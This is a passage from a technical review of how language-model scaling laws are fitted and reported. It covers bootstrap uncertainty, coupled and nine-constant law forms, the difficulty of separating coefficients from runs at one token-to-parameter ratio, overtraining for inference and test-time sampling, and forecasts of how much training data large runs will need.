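The range also depends on how good a fit has to be to count. This comparison counted any fit at least as good as the one an ordinary search found, whose objective was up to 180% above the minimum. A statistical cut-off would often be stricter. With 123 runs, five constants, squared errors and independent noise of constant size, the 95% range for one prediction includes only fits whose sum of squares is within about 3% of the minimum. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore reflect both real ambiguity in the data and a poor search. The statistical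 cut-off is much looser for small studies. It is about 80% with ten runs and three constants, so the 1% tolerance that Mlodozeniec and Frei used to draw the envelope in their artificial example was conservative.

An envelope gives no probabilities either, and its extremes may be unlikely. Delphi's developers accurately forecast the loss of their largest run, but equally good fits to the same small runs can disagree widely at that scale. One accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that the data had ruled out the other fits.

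### Reporting a surface fit

Li and colleagues surveyed papers on scaling laws and found that many do not describe the search method or the objective. Without these details, a reader cannot check for errors like the one in the Chinchilla paper.

Suppose a team has 60 independent runs at many tokens-per-parameter ratios, with budgets up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and wants to plan a run 100 times larger. Before fitting, it should set aside several of its largest runs, including some with high ratios if it plans to overtrain the final model. It should then fit the remaining runs and repeat the fit with a tolerance 100 times stricter and a denser grid of starting points. If the fitted constants change, the first search had not found the best fit.

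The team next compares the predictions with the losses of the runs it set aside, and publishes the errors. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, a 2026 study of image models, tested its laws this way on larger training budgets. It also gives intervals for the average prediction error, but notes that they leave out the uncertainty from fitting the laws and from random variation between training runs. A small error on runs ten times larger than the fitted ones is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a run 100 times larger.

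After this check, the team can refit the law to all 60 runs and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. The team draws 60 runs at random from the 60, with replacement, and refits all five constants to this sample until the search converges. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, because with only 100 repetitions the lowest 5% of the results would consist of five refits. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 repetitions, and *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500. It also plotted the fitted constants against each other, which shows the pairs that trade off.

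Some studies leave out a few runs each time instead. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law to 100 random selections of 90% of the runs and takes the narrow intervals as a sign of stability. But any two selections share most of their runs, so the estimates vary less than the true standard error would imply. When a fraction f of the runs is sampled without replacement, the spread of the estimates is about √((1−f)/f) times the true standard error, which is a third of it for 90% samples and half for 80% samples. Leaving out one run at a time, as Volkova and colleagues did, is useful for finding influential runs, but the spread is even smaller and needs rescaling to give a standard error.

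Resampling whole runs can fail if only a few of them have an unusual ratio of tokens to parameters, because each run is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If 59 of the 60 runs had 20 tokens per parameter and one had 400, more than a third of the refits would include only one ratio and could barely separate A from B. A residual bootstrap avoids this by keeping every N and D and shuffling the residuals between runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a variant that randomly flips the sign of each residual. It starts every refit from the original solution, which is safe only if the search then converges.

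The estimates of α and β can have wide confidence intervals. *M3* (2026), which introduces a model of financial market activity, fitted the Chinchilla law to 20 losses from five model sizes and four token budgets. The 95% intervals from 2,000 residual bootstraps were 0.26 to 0.51 for α and 0.19 to 0.46 for β. The paper states that these intervals assume the law has the right form and do not measure random variation between training runs, since each combination of size and budget was run only once.

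Errors in the constants are correlated, so separate intervals for α and β are not enough to work out the uncertainty of the best ratio. The team can account for this by calculating the best ratio and the planned run's predicted loss from each refit, then reporting the middle 95% of both. Percentiles are better than a standard error for a lopsided quantity such as B, which cannot be negative even though the range 12,530 ± 61,650 includes negative values.

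The team can then add the range of predictions from near-best fits to the full data. With 60 runs, five constants and squared errors, a 95% cut-off includes every fit whose sum of squares is within about 7% of the minimum. If this range is much wider than the bootstrap interval, the refits may be stopping early or exploring only one group of solutions. The published exponents should have at least four decimal places, because rounding β to two places can change the data term by up to 16% at 10 trillion tokens.

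## Does the form of the law change what can be recovered?

A surface fit can fail even when the search converges and the runs cover many ratios, because the formula may be wrong. The Chinchilla law, for example, assumes that the gain from extra data does not depend on model size. A law with more constants can drop that assumption, but fitting it means estimating more constants from the runs. A law with fewer constants is easier to fit but assumes more.

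### Testing whether size and data interact

The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes as tokens increase. It is zero in any law that adds a function of N to a function of D. Videau and colleagues estimated it on the Farseer runs without assuming a law. They fitted a polynomial to the runs nearest each point and read off the coefficient of the product of the two variables. The mixed derivative was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, which means that larger models gain more from extra data.

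The interaction is easy to miss because it is small. The slopes that Videau and colleagues measured imply that ten times more tokens made an extra parameter about 35% more useful, and ten times more parameters made an extra token about 17% more useful. By comparison, an extra parameter is about 95% less useful once the model is ten times larger.

Second derivatives magnify noise, so it helps that another analysis supports the same conclusion. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which produced the Farseer runs, compared runs whose token counts differed by a factor of √2 and found that the gain from data depended on model size. Under its fitted law, 1% more tokens at 10 billion tokens lowers the loss of a 6.4-billion-parameter model by about a third more than that of a 200-million-parameter model. However, both analyses use the same runs, so they cannot show that the interaction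 is general.

### One extra exponent

Videau and colleagues' coupled law raises the sum of the two terms to a power:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ + E

(They write the outer exponent as k, but it is γ here because k already stands for the ratio of tokens to parameters.) If γ is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. If E is 0 and β is 1, it has the form that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, in which size and data also interact. At a fixed model size, the benefit of extra parameters is proportional to the inner sum raised to the power γ−1. More data shrinks that sum, which increases the benefit when γ is below 1, as the mixed derivative requires.

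The fitted γ was 0.41 on the full Farseer grid and 0.31 on SK-Grid, both far from 1. For held-out larger models, the coupled law's average error was about a third of the Chinchilla law's on Farseer and about half on SK-Grid. Its advantage was even larger with the L-shaped grid.

The advantage is smaller on other data. On computer code and on the original Chinchilla runs, γ was between 0.77 and 0.90. For the largest Chinchilla models, the coupled law's error was slightly higher, at 1.28% against 1.16%. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in how the teams tuned learning rates and batch sizes partly explain why the interaction varies between datasets.

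Some of the Chinchilla law's errors also come from a poor estimate of E. To test this, Videau and colleagues took pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, so they could fit the remaining constants to the differences and estimate E afterwards. For the most distant Farseer runs, this reduced the Chinchilla law's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, well below the coupled law's 2.31%. On SK-Grid it reduced the error only from 5.17% to 3.67%, against 0.70% for the coupled law. The interaction therefore matters a great deal on SK-Grid, but the far-range Farseer result isn't evidence for it.

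The extra exponent also makes E harder to recover, because a smaller γ makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly at large scales, which looks much like a higher floor. None of the runs is large enough to tell the two apart. On Farseer, E falls from 0.45 in the Chinchilla law to 0.03 in the coupled law, but Videau and colleagues do not interpret this as evidence that text is almost perfectly predictable.

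### The same formula, a different best ratio

The outer exponent γ does not change the formula for the best ratio, because raising a positive quantity to a positive power preserves order. At a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where A/N^α + B/D^β is lowest, so the formula contains neither γ nor E. But freeing γ changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β, which changes the ratio the formula gives. The next table applies the formula to the constants that Videau and colleagues report for the full grids. The table's smaller budget is near the top of both grids.

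| Runs | Law | α | β | Best ratio at 10²¹ operations | At 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 250 | 450 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 90 | 34 |
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 19 | 30 |
| SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 38 | 79 |

These figures are approximate because of rounding. Videau and colleagues give about 380 instead of the 450, and their range of 20 to 40 for the measured slopes also covers the coupled law. They describe this budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but it is nearly 5,000 times the largest budget on the grid they fitted.

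On Farseer, the coupled law lowers the best ratio and reverses its trend with compute. On SK-Grid, it roughly doubles the best ratio, which rises with compute under both laws. A developer therefore cannot apply a simple correction to an existing Chinchilla fit.

If the coupled law is right for Farseer, training at the Chinchilla law's ratio would take about 10% more compute than necessary at 10²¹ operations. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, using 380 tokens per parameter instead of 34 would take over 60% more. The flat minimum limits the extra compute needed after choosing the wrong form within the range of the experiments, but not far beyond it.

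### What the extra exponent requires of the runs

On a single ray with α = β, the coupled law becomes

L = E + ψ^γ/N^(αγ), where ψ = A + B/k^α

The runs determine E, the product αγ and ψ^γ, but not α or γ separately. For example, doubling both inner exponents, halving γ and squaring ψ leaves every loss on the ray unchanged. This ambiguity is new, and A and B are still as hard to separate as before.

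A second ratio is enough to determine the Chinchilla law but not this one. The second ratio adds one more value of ψ^γ, which gives four known quantities for five unknowns (A, B, γ, E and the shared inner exponent). The table shows two laws that predict the same loss for every model size at both 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. The last four columns give the reducible loss of a model with 1 billion parameters.

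| Law | A | B | Best ratio | At 2 tokens per parameter | At 20 | At 89 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, α = β = 0.35 | 600 | 1,712 | 20 | 1.376 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.574 |
| γ = 0.5, α = β = 0.70 | 547,000 | 7.27 million | 40 | 1.587 | 0.850 | 0.656 | 0.574 |

A team that trained only at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter could not tell whether the best ratio was 20 or 40. Runs at 89 tokens per parameter would separate the two laws, which strengthens the case for the third ratio that Kricheli and colleagues recommend. The difference in loss there is only 0.02, so a team whose losses have a typical error of 0.01 would want several runs. If α and β differ, each ray curves slightly, but the curvature is poor evidence for γ for the same reason that it is poor evidence for A and B.

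### Laws with eight or nine constants

Li and colleagues went further and let every part of the law depend on model size:

L = F(N) + B(N)/D^β(N)

F is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are now functions of N. Each of the three functions has the form exp(aN^p + b), with its own a, p and b, so the law has nine constants. In the published fit, the data exponent β falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion.

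Li and colleagues tested the nine-constant law on six runs outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law. But when Videau and colleagues refitted it to the full and L-shaped grids of Farseer and SK-Grid, its errors were larger than the coupled law's on every set of held-out runs. It beat the Chinchilla law in every test when fitted to the L-shaped grids, but only on the most distant runs when fitted to the full grids. After trying several search methods, they concluded that the law may have done worse partly because it is hard to fit. Li and colleagues' own method relies on evenly spaced token budgets for each model size, which many designs lack.

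The nine-constant law has no closed formula for the best ratio. Li and colleagues found numerically that the ratio rises steadily with compute, whereas Videau and colleagues found from the Farseer runs that it falls. The high ratios of recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which Li and colleagues cite, are weak support for a rising ratio because developers often overtrain on purpose. The printed constants are also too coarse to show which result is right. They give a best ratio of about 14 for a model with 10 billion parameters, but changing the power of N in B(N) from −0.1 to −0.0995 raises it to about 34.

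Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give a separate comparison. They propose an eight-constant law that also covers training on repeated data:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^p/D^q

T counts every token processed, D counts only distinct tokens, and L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly. Bryant and Liu fitted several laws to five published collections of runs, holding out the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the typical error on the held-out runs as an approximate percentage.

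| Collection | Chinchilla law (5 constants) | Bryant and Liu's law (8) | Farseer law (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Farseer | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Overtrained models | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Runs with repeated data | 9.3 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

On the Farseer runs, the nine-constant law does much better in Bryant and Liu's tests than in Videau and colleagues' full-grid tests, perhaps because Bryant and Liu gave it more starting points than they gave the other laws. Bryant and Liu's own law also lets model size and data interact, with the same sign as in the coupled law, because h/(1 + h) flattens as h grows.

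Bryant and Liu's law predicts best in every row, but a fit can forecast accurately without recovering the law's constants. On the Chinchilla runs, some of them remain almost undetermined: the 95% interval is 0.11 to 5.11 for β and 0.42 to 1.88 for E. Each token in those runs counts as new, so T always equals D. Since the fitted p is also close to zero, the last two terms of h are nearly interchangeable powers of D. This is the same problem as on the ray, except that T and D move together instead of N and D.

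### Fixing the exponents

By contrast, *Neural Scaling Universality* fixes both exponents at 1/3, based on a theory of training. In that theory, the loss is a sum of three contributions: one falls as training time to the power −1/3, one is inversely proportional to the network's width, and one is inversely proportional to its depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to depth times width squared. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as the cube of the width, so the model term falls as N^(−1/3).

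The best ratio is then (B/A)³ at every budget. On the Farseer runs, A is 331 and B is 918, so the ratio is 21.3, with a standard error of 0.5.

If every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, setting the two exponents equal merges A and B into a single coefficient, so they can't be estimated separately. Unequal exponents put a bend in the loss curve that gives a little information about each, but measuring it takes very accurate runs, so assuming equal exponents loses little in practice.

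Assuming that both exponents are 1/3 makes the coefficient estimates much more precise when the runs cover many ratios of tokens to parameters, because a change in an exponent can no longer offset a change in its coefficient. On the Chinchilla runs, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit had standard errors of 26% for A and 62% for B. *Neural Scaling Universality*, which fixes the exponents, gives standard errors below 1% for both.

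Those small standard errors are correct only if the fixed exponents are correct. With fixed exponents, the estimate of E on the Chinchilla runs is 1.762, with a standard error of 0.003. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is about 18 times the first standard error but less than twice the second, so the larger standard error gives a better idea of how well the data determine E.

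The best ratio is also less certain than its reported error suggests. The same paper fits the Chinchilla runs twice, once with separate terms for width and depth and once with a single model term. The first fit gives 36.4 ± 2.1 tokens per parameter, and the constants of the second give about 24. The higher figure is for models with the ideal proportion of width to depth, but according to the paper, the Chinchilla models were already close to it.

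The ±0.5 for Farseer is doubtful for similar reasons. The fit leaves out the 80 runs with the highest losses, a fifth of the data, a number chosen because it gave the smallest standard errors. When the exponents were free, the remaining runs gave 0.30 for α and 0.349 for β. That value of α is more than three standard errors below 1/3. With those exponents, the best ratio would fall by 16% for each tenfold increase in compute, and by half over a 10,000-fold increase.

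The ratio of 21.3 is far below both Farseer ratios at 10²¹ operations in the earlier table, and the choice of exponents may not be the only reason. For a model with 200 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the fixed-exponent law gives a loss of about 2.5, while Videau and colleagues' constants give about 1.2. The two papers evidently used different measures of loss. Different units would not change the best ratio, but measuring the loss on different text could.

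### Sharing constants between optimisers

A milder way to reduce the number of free constants is to share them between related sets of runs. Volkova and colleagues made separate fits for five optimisers and got values of A from 449 to 4,966, but much of that variation came from the trade-off between A and α rather than from differences between the optimisers.

They therefore fitted all five constants to AdamW only and gave each of the other optimisers two multipliers:

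L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

If ρ_D is 2, training with an optimiser on a given number of tokens works as well as training with AdamW on twice as many. ρ_N is the equivalent multiplier for parameters. For the optimiser Muon, ρ_D was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another trained on different text, while ρ_N stayed close to 1 on both. With the AdamW exponents for the first family, these multipliers roughly halve the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which supports the earlier suggestion that Muon contributed to the low ratios in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

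To test the method, Volkova and colleagues fitted the law to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 1.5 billion. Sharing the constants more than halved the squared error of these predictions compared with leaving all five constants free. But it made the fit worse within the range of the small runs. For Muon on the first family, the reported error in that range was 27 times larger than with separate fits.

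This method also needs runs at several ratios. Volkova and colleagues used four, from 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. If α and β were equal and every run had the same ratio, each new optimiser would provide one value of ψ, which is not enough to determine two multipliers.

### Regression without a formula

A fit that assumes no scaling law can also give the best ratio. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* used the reconstructed Chinchilla runs to predict the loss from N and D with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts each loss from runs with similar N and D. Across 20 random splits, both methods had little more than half the Chinchilla law's mean squared error on held-out runs.

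The researchers calculated the neural network's predicted loss over a fine grid of N and D and picked the allocation with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.482, close to the 0.513 from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. A constant ratio requires an exponent of 0.5, so the number of tokens per parameter rises slightly with compute under the first estimate and falls slightly under the second.

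The predictions were less accurate near the edges of the data, and for some collections the best allocation lay outside the tested range. The researchers therefore chose by hand which budgets to include, and the fitted exponents were sensitive to that choice. The network also gives no estimate of A, B or E, and no basis for forecasting a much larger run. If it were trained only on runs at one ratio, it would still return predictions for other ratios, but they would depend on the network's design rather than on any measured loss.

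### Bias and variance

Training more runs reduces the variance caused by noise in the fitted constants, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by using the wrong form. Adding constants usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the better choice of form depends on how many runs there are and how widely they are spread.

A team with more than a hundred runs at many sizes and ratios can fit γ as a free parameter. If the estimate is close to 1, as it nearly was for code, the Chinchilla law is adequate. If it is well below 1, as on SK-Grid, an additive law is likely to mislead at extreme ratios. Most published studies have fewer than 50 runs, and in that case it is often better to take the exponents from a larger study of similar models. A wrong exponent will bias the result, so the team should repeat the fit with other plausible values.

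The natural way to compare forms is to test how well they predict held-out runs, which should include the largest models and the most extreme ratios available. Random splits are too easy a test, since the Chinchilla law explained over 99% of the variation in loss within both of Videau and colleagues' full grids. Several forms may still predict the held-out runs about equally well but give different best ratios. The team should then report the ratio under each form, because the standard error from any single fit doesn't include the variation between forms.

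## What can a law fitted at one ratio forecast?

A team whose runs all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters can forecast the loss of a larger model if that model has the same ratio. The runs show how the loss falls when parameters and tokens grow in proportion, and the larger model continues that trend. Forecasting the loss of a model with a different ratio is harder, because the team needs to estimate the coefficients A and B separately.

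### Larger models at the same ratio

When every run has the same ratio k, the compute budget alone determines the size of the model. The reduced model for equal exponents can therefore be written as a law in compute:

L = E + ψ(6k/C)^(α/2), where ψ = A + B/k^α

According to Videau and colleagues, the leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on one-variable laws of this kind to forecast their largest runs.

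They tested such laws on the Farseer runs, which they sorted into 14 groups, each with a constant ratio, from 1.8 to 158 tokens per parameter. In every group they held out the eight runs that used the most compute. They fitted a separate power law to the remaining runs in each group, and three two-variable laws to the remaining runs from all groups together. The table gives the average percentage error on the 112 held-out runs.

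| Law | 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter | 10 to 40 | 56 to 158 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Chinchilla law | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Nine-constant Farseer law | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Coupled law | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The separate power laws were more accurate than the Chinchilla law in every range, even though each was fitted to only a fraction of the runs. Their advantage was largest between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. A power law for one ratio requires no assumption about how model size and data combine, so it avoids the Chinchilla law's error on runs where the two interact. The coupled law includes the interaction and can be fitted to all 14 groups, which is probably why it was the most accurate overall.

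A team can't tell from any one of the 14 power laws which ratio is best. It could compare the laws' predictions at the same compute budget, but only because it had trained models at 14 ratios.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared one-variable and two-variable laws on a quantity that is harder to predict, the probability that a model solves a school mathematics problem at least once in a given number of attempts. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict the result of the largest model after 300 billion tokens. They added runs with progressively more compute to the fit and checked the prediction after each addition. The constants of both laws stabilized only once the fit included runs within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute. The two-variable law matched the runs in the fit more closely, but it predicted the largest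 model's result only slightly better when the number of attempts was small, and no better when it was large.

This suggests that adding a second variable does little to extend the range of a forecast. However, the Pythia checkpoints cover a very wide range of ratios, so this is not a direct test of runs at one ratio.

### Models at a different ratio

Suppose the team has fitted ψ at ratio k and wants to know what would happen if it trained a model of the same size at a higher ratio, k′. With equal exponents, the loss falls by

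B(k^(−α) − k′^(−α))/N^α

The forecast depends on B, and runs at one ratio are consistent with any value of B from zero to ψk^α. If α is 0.35, moving from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter could therefore lower the reducible loss by 0 to 55%.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how many tokens future models will need, and of how much past progress came from larger models and how much from more data. It does not affect every use of a scaling law, though. Kricheli and colleagues note that one single-ratio study in their audit used its law only to choose a mixture of training data, which doesn't depend on separating A from B. Another study recommended 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter for a type of model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. Its runs used 7.57 to 488 tokens per parameter, so the lowest ratio it tested was about eleven times the highest it recommended.

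A forecast at a new ratio can succeed if the small runs are well chosen. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted a law to just five runs. Four of them, with 11 million to 411 million parameters, had 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth was another model with 11 million parameters, trained on 320 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues assumed equal exponents and wrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute and the ratio:

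L = E + (Ak^(α/2) + Bk^(−α/2))(6/C)^(α/2)

At every ratio, the reducible loss falls as the same power of compute, and only the coefficient changes. In a larger set of experiments, the lines of reducible loss against compute were nearly parallel on logarithmic axes for ratios from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, consistent with a shared exponent.

The fitted law predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%. This model had 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the assumed compute-optimal ratio of 20. Training it took about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The law also predicted the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter to within 0.7%.

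The run at 320 tokens per parameter used only about 1% of the compute for the five small runs, but without it the others could not have separated A from B. If both exponents are 0.35, the condition number for A and B in this design is about 100, the target Kricheli and colleagues recommend. In the earlier example, three pairs of A and B make identical predictions at 20 tokens per parameter. At 640 tokens per parameter, the predictions of the first and third pairs for a model with 1.4 billion parameters differ by 0.27, more than 10% of a loss of 2.5.

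Five runs can barely check a law with four constants, and the forecasts also depended partly on the assumption of equal exponents. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and that the law often failed for models trained on English web text and tested on computer code.

### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Developers overtrain models to save compute after training, when each token that a model reads or writes takes about 2N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore looked for the model that reaches a chosen loss with the least compute for training and use combined. If users will send and receive S tokens over the model's lifetime, the quantity to minimise is

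6ND + 2NS

There is no general formula for the answer, so Sardana and colleagues found it numerically. But their equations give a simple balance condition:

αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β

When S is zero, this is the ordinary condition for a compute-optimal model. When S is above zero, 1% more parameters raises total compute by 1%, while 1% more training tokens raises only the training portion. The 1% increase in parameters therefore has to lower the loss by more than the 1% increase in tokens to justify the extra compute.

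If the exponents are equal, the best ratio is the compute-optimal ratio multiplied by (1 + S/(3D))^(1/α), where D is the number of training tokens and S is the number of tokens the model handles in use. With α = 0.35 and a compute-optimal ratio of 20, the best ratio is about 45 when S = D. It is about 145 when S = 3D, at which point use takes as much compute as training.

Sardana and colleagues also minimised the cost in dollars. They assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training but at only 1% when generating text, because a model produces its output one token at a time. The table shows the models they recommend in place of three compute-optimal models with the same loss.

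| Model to replace | Tokens in use | Least total compute | Least total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 39 tokens per parameter | 200 billion | 5.4 billion, 68 | 2.9 billion, 320 |
| 30 billion, 52 | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion, 199 | 8.6 billion, 1,410 |
| 70 billion, 61 | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion, 190 | 21.5 billion, 1,256 |

For the largest model, the replacement saves 12% of the compute or 54% of the cost. The very high ratios in the last column depend on the 1% figure, so a developer that uses its chips more efficiently when serving users should choose a lower ratio.

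The recommendations also depend on A and B, for which Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants. Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss and expects the new model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The balance condition gives about 20 billion parameters and 275 tokens per parameter with the original constants, and about 35 billion parameters and 110 tokens per parameter with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. If the refit is right, the smaller model's loss would be 0.016 above the target. A compute-optimal model could reach that higher loss with about 40% less compute than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

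Many developers now also have a model attempt a problem several times, which makes small models more attractive still. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, n, to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + H/n^h

Here L is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one attempt is correct, and H and h are two more fitted constants. They fixed the compute available for the attempts as well as the compute for training, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The balance condition becomes

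αA/N^α = βB/D^β + hH/n^h

A larger model now loses both training tokens and attempts, so the best size is smaller than in the ordinary law.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On eight sets of questions, they compared models that were each trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations and given equal compute for attempts at the questions. A heavily overtrained model did best on all eight sets. On six of them, the best model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. The best models on the other two had about 190 and 600 tokens per parameter, while the models that were best by the ordinary Chinchilla criterion had between 5 and 21.

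On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time with about 27 attempts. The model with 455 million parameters, trained on 21 tokens per parameter, succeeded 27.3% of the time with about two attempts. The smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, close to the most in the study, so an even smaller one might have done better.

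These ratios may not carry over to larger models or other uses. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and most scored very low on several of the tests. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code with automatic tests. A user who must pick one of 27 answers without such a check would gain less. Fine-tuning the models for particular tasks lowered the recommended ratio somewhat, but it stayed well above 20.

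### The ratio in released models

Developers have moved in the direction these calculations suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter in models anyone can download grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. By then, recent models were trained on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. The table gives both ratios for some of the models in Epoch AI's data, which ends in July 2025. Chinchilla is included only for comparison because DeepMind did not release it.

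| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |

Part of the trend comes from the switch to mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter if you count all their parameters. But the ratio also rose in dense models, which use every parameter on every token, and it increased sevenfold between the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The number of active parameters is a better guide than the total to the compute needed to run a model. The ratio from either count isn't directly comparable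 with Chinchilla's 20, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that figure from dense models.

A law fitted only at 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a poor basis for forecasting most of these models. It would be more useful for the largest model in a family, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

### Dividing the credit between size and data

When a new model is larger than its predecessor and trained on more tokens, forecasters often want to know which change helped more. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same, the total improvement is easy to predict. With α at 0.35, using ten times as many parameters and tokens lowers the reducible loss by 55%. But model size could account for anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of that improvement, judging by the three pairs of A and B in the earlier example.

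A law fitted to runs at several ratios can still forecast poorly if the ratios are too close together. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and fitted the Chinchilla law to progressively larger subsets. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, but more slowly than the fits to ordinary ratios predicted. They obtained β = 0.13 and B = 26 from the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and β = 0.24 and B = 139 from all the runs.

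The difference matters for judging progress between versions of Llama. Meta trained the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and the Llama 3 model with 8 billion on 15 trillion. The extra tokens lower the loss by about 0.15 under the first set of constants and about 0.06 under the second. An analyst who used the first set would attribute about two and a half times as much of the improvement to the extra tokens as one who used the second, and too little to better architecture or data quality.

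The form of the law may be partly responsible. None of the fits matched the smallest model's long runs well, as one would expect if small models gain less from extra data, which is the case in the coupled law. Roberts and colleagues saw a similar error when they fitted their law to 85 models at more ordinary ratios and used it to predict heavily overtrained ones. Their predictions were somewhat too optimistic and had an average error of 2.8%.

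### How many tokens will a large run need?

For a given compute budget C, the number of training tokens is √(kC/6), so it grows with the square root of the token-to-parameter ratio k. A budget of 10²⁷ operations is about 26 times Llama 3's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a 26-fold increase takes about two years.

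At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size needs 58 trillion tokens for a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. At 200, it needs 183 trillion for a model with 0.9 trillion parameters. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives Epoch AI's latest estimate of the stock of public text written by people, which is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times.

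| Share of the stock used by a run of 10²⁷ operations | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| If the stock is 100 trillion tokens | 58% | 183% |
| If it is 300 trillion | 19% | 61% |
| If it is 1,000 trillion | 6% | 18% |

Under the central estimate, a single run would use up the stock at 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations if the ratio is 20, and at 2.7 × 10²⁷ if it is 200. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run at the higher ratio would use up the stock about 1.4 years earlier.

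Even a forecaster who assumes that developers will train at the compute-optimal ratio needs accurate values of A and B. At 10²⁷ operations, the refitted Chinchilla constants give a best ratio of 15, or 50 trillion tokens, and the original constants give 113, or 137 trillion. The difference in loss is small because the minimum is flat, but the token forecasts still differ by a factor of 2.7. With both exponents fixed at 1/3, as in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a 10% error in B/A changes the best ratio by a third and the number of tokens by 15%.

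Villalobos and colleagues projected that models would use the full stock in 2028 if developers trained at the compute-optimal ratio, in 2027 at five times that ratio, and in 2025 at a hundred times. The 2025 projection has not come true among the open models in Epoch AI's data. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 15.5 trillion tokens, about 5% of the estimated stock.

Developers could also respond to a shortage by using private or machine-generated text, which the estimate does not count, or by making models larger without adding tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the second option could be worth up to about two orders of magnitude of extra compute before the gains run out. Under the Chinchilla law, that limit depends only on the exponents, so the dispute over A and B does not affect it. The limit is a factor of 51 with the original constants and 56 with the refit.
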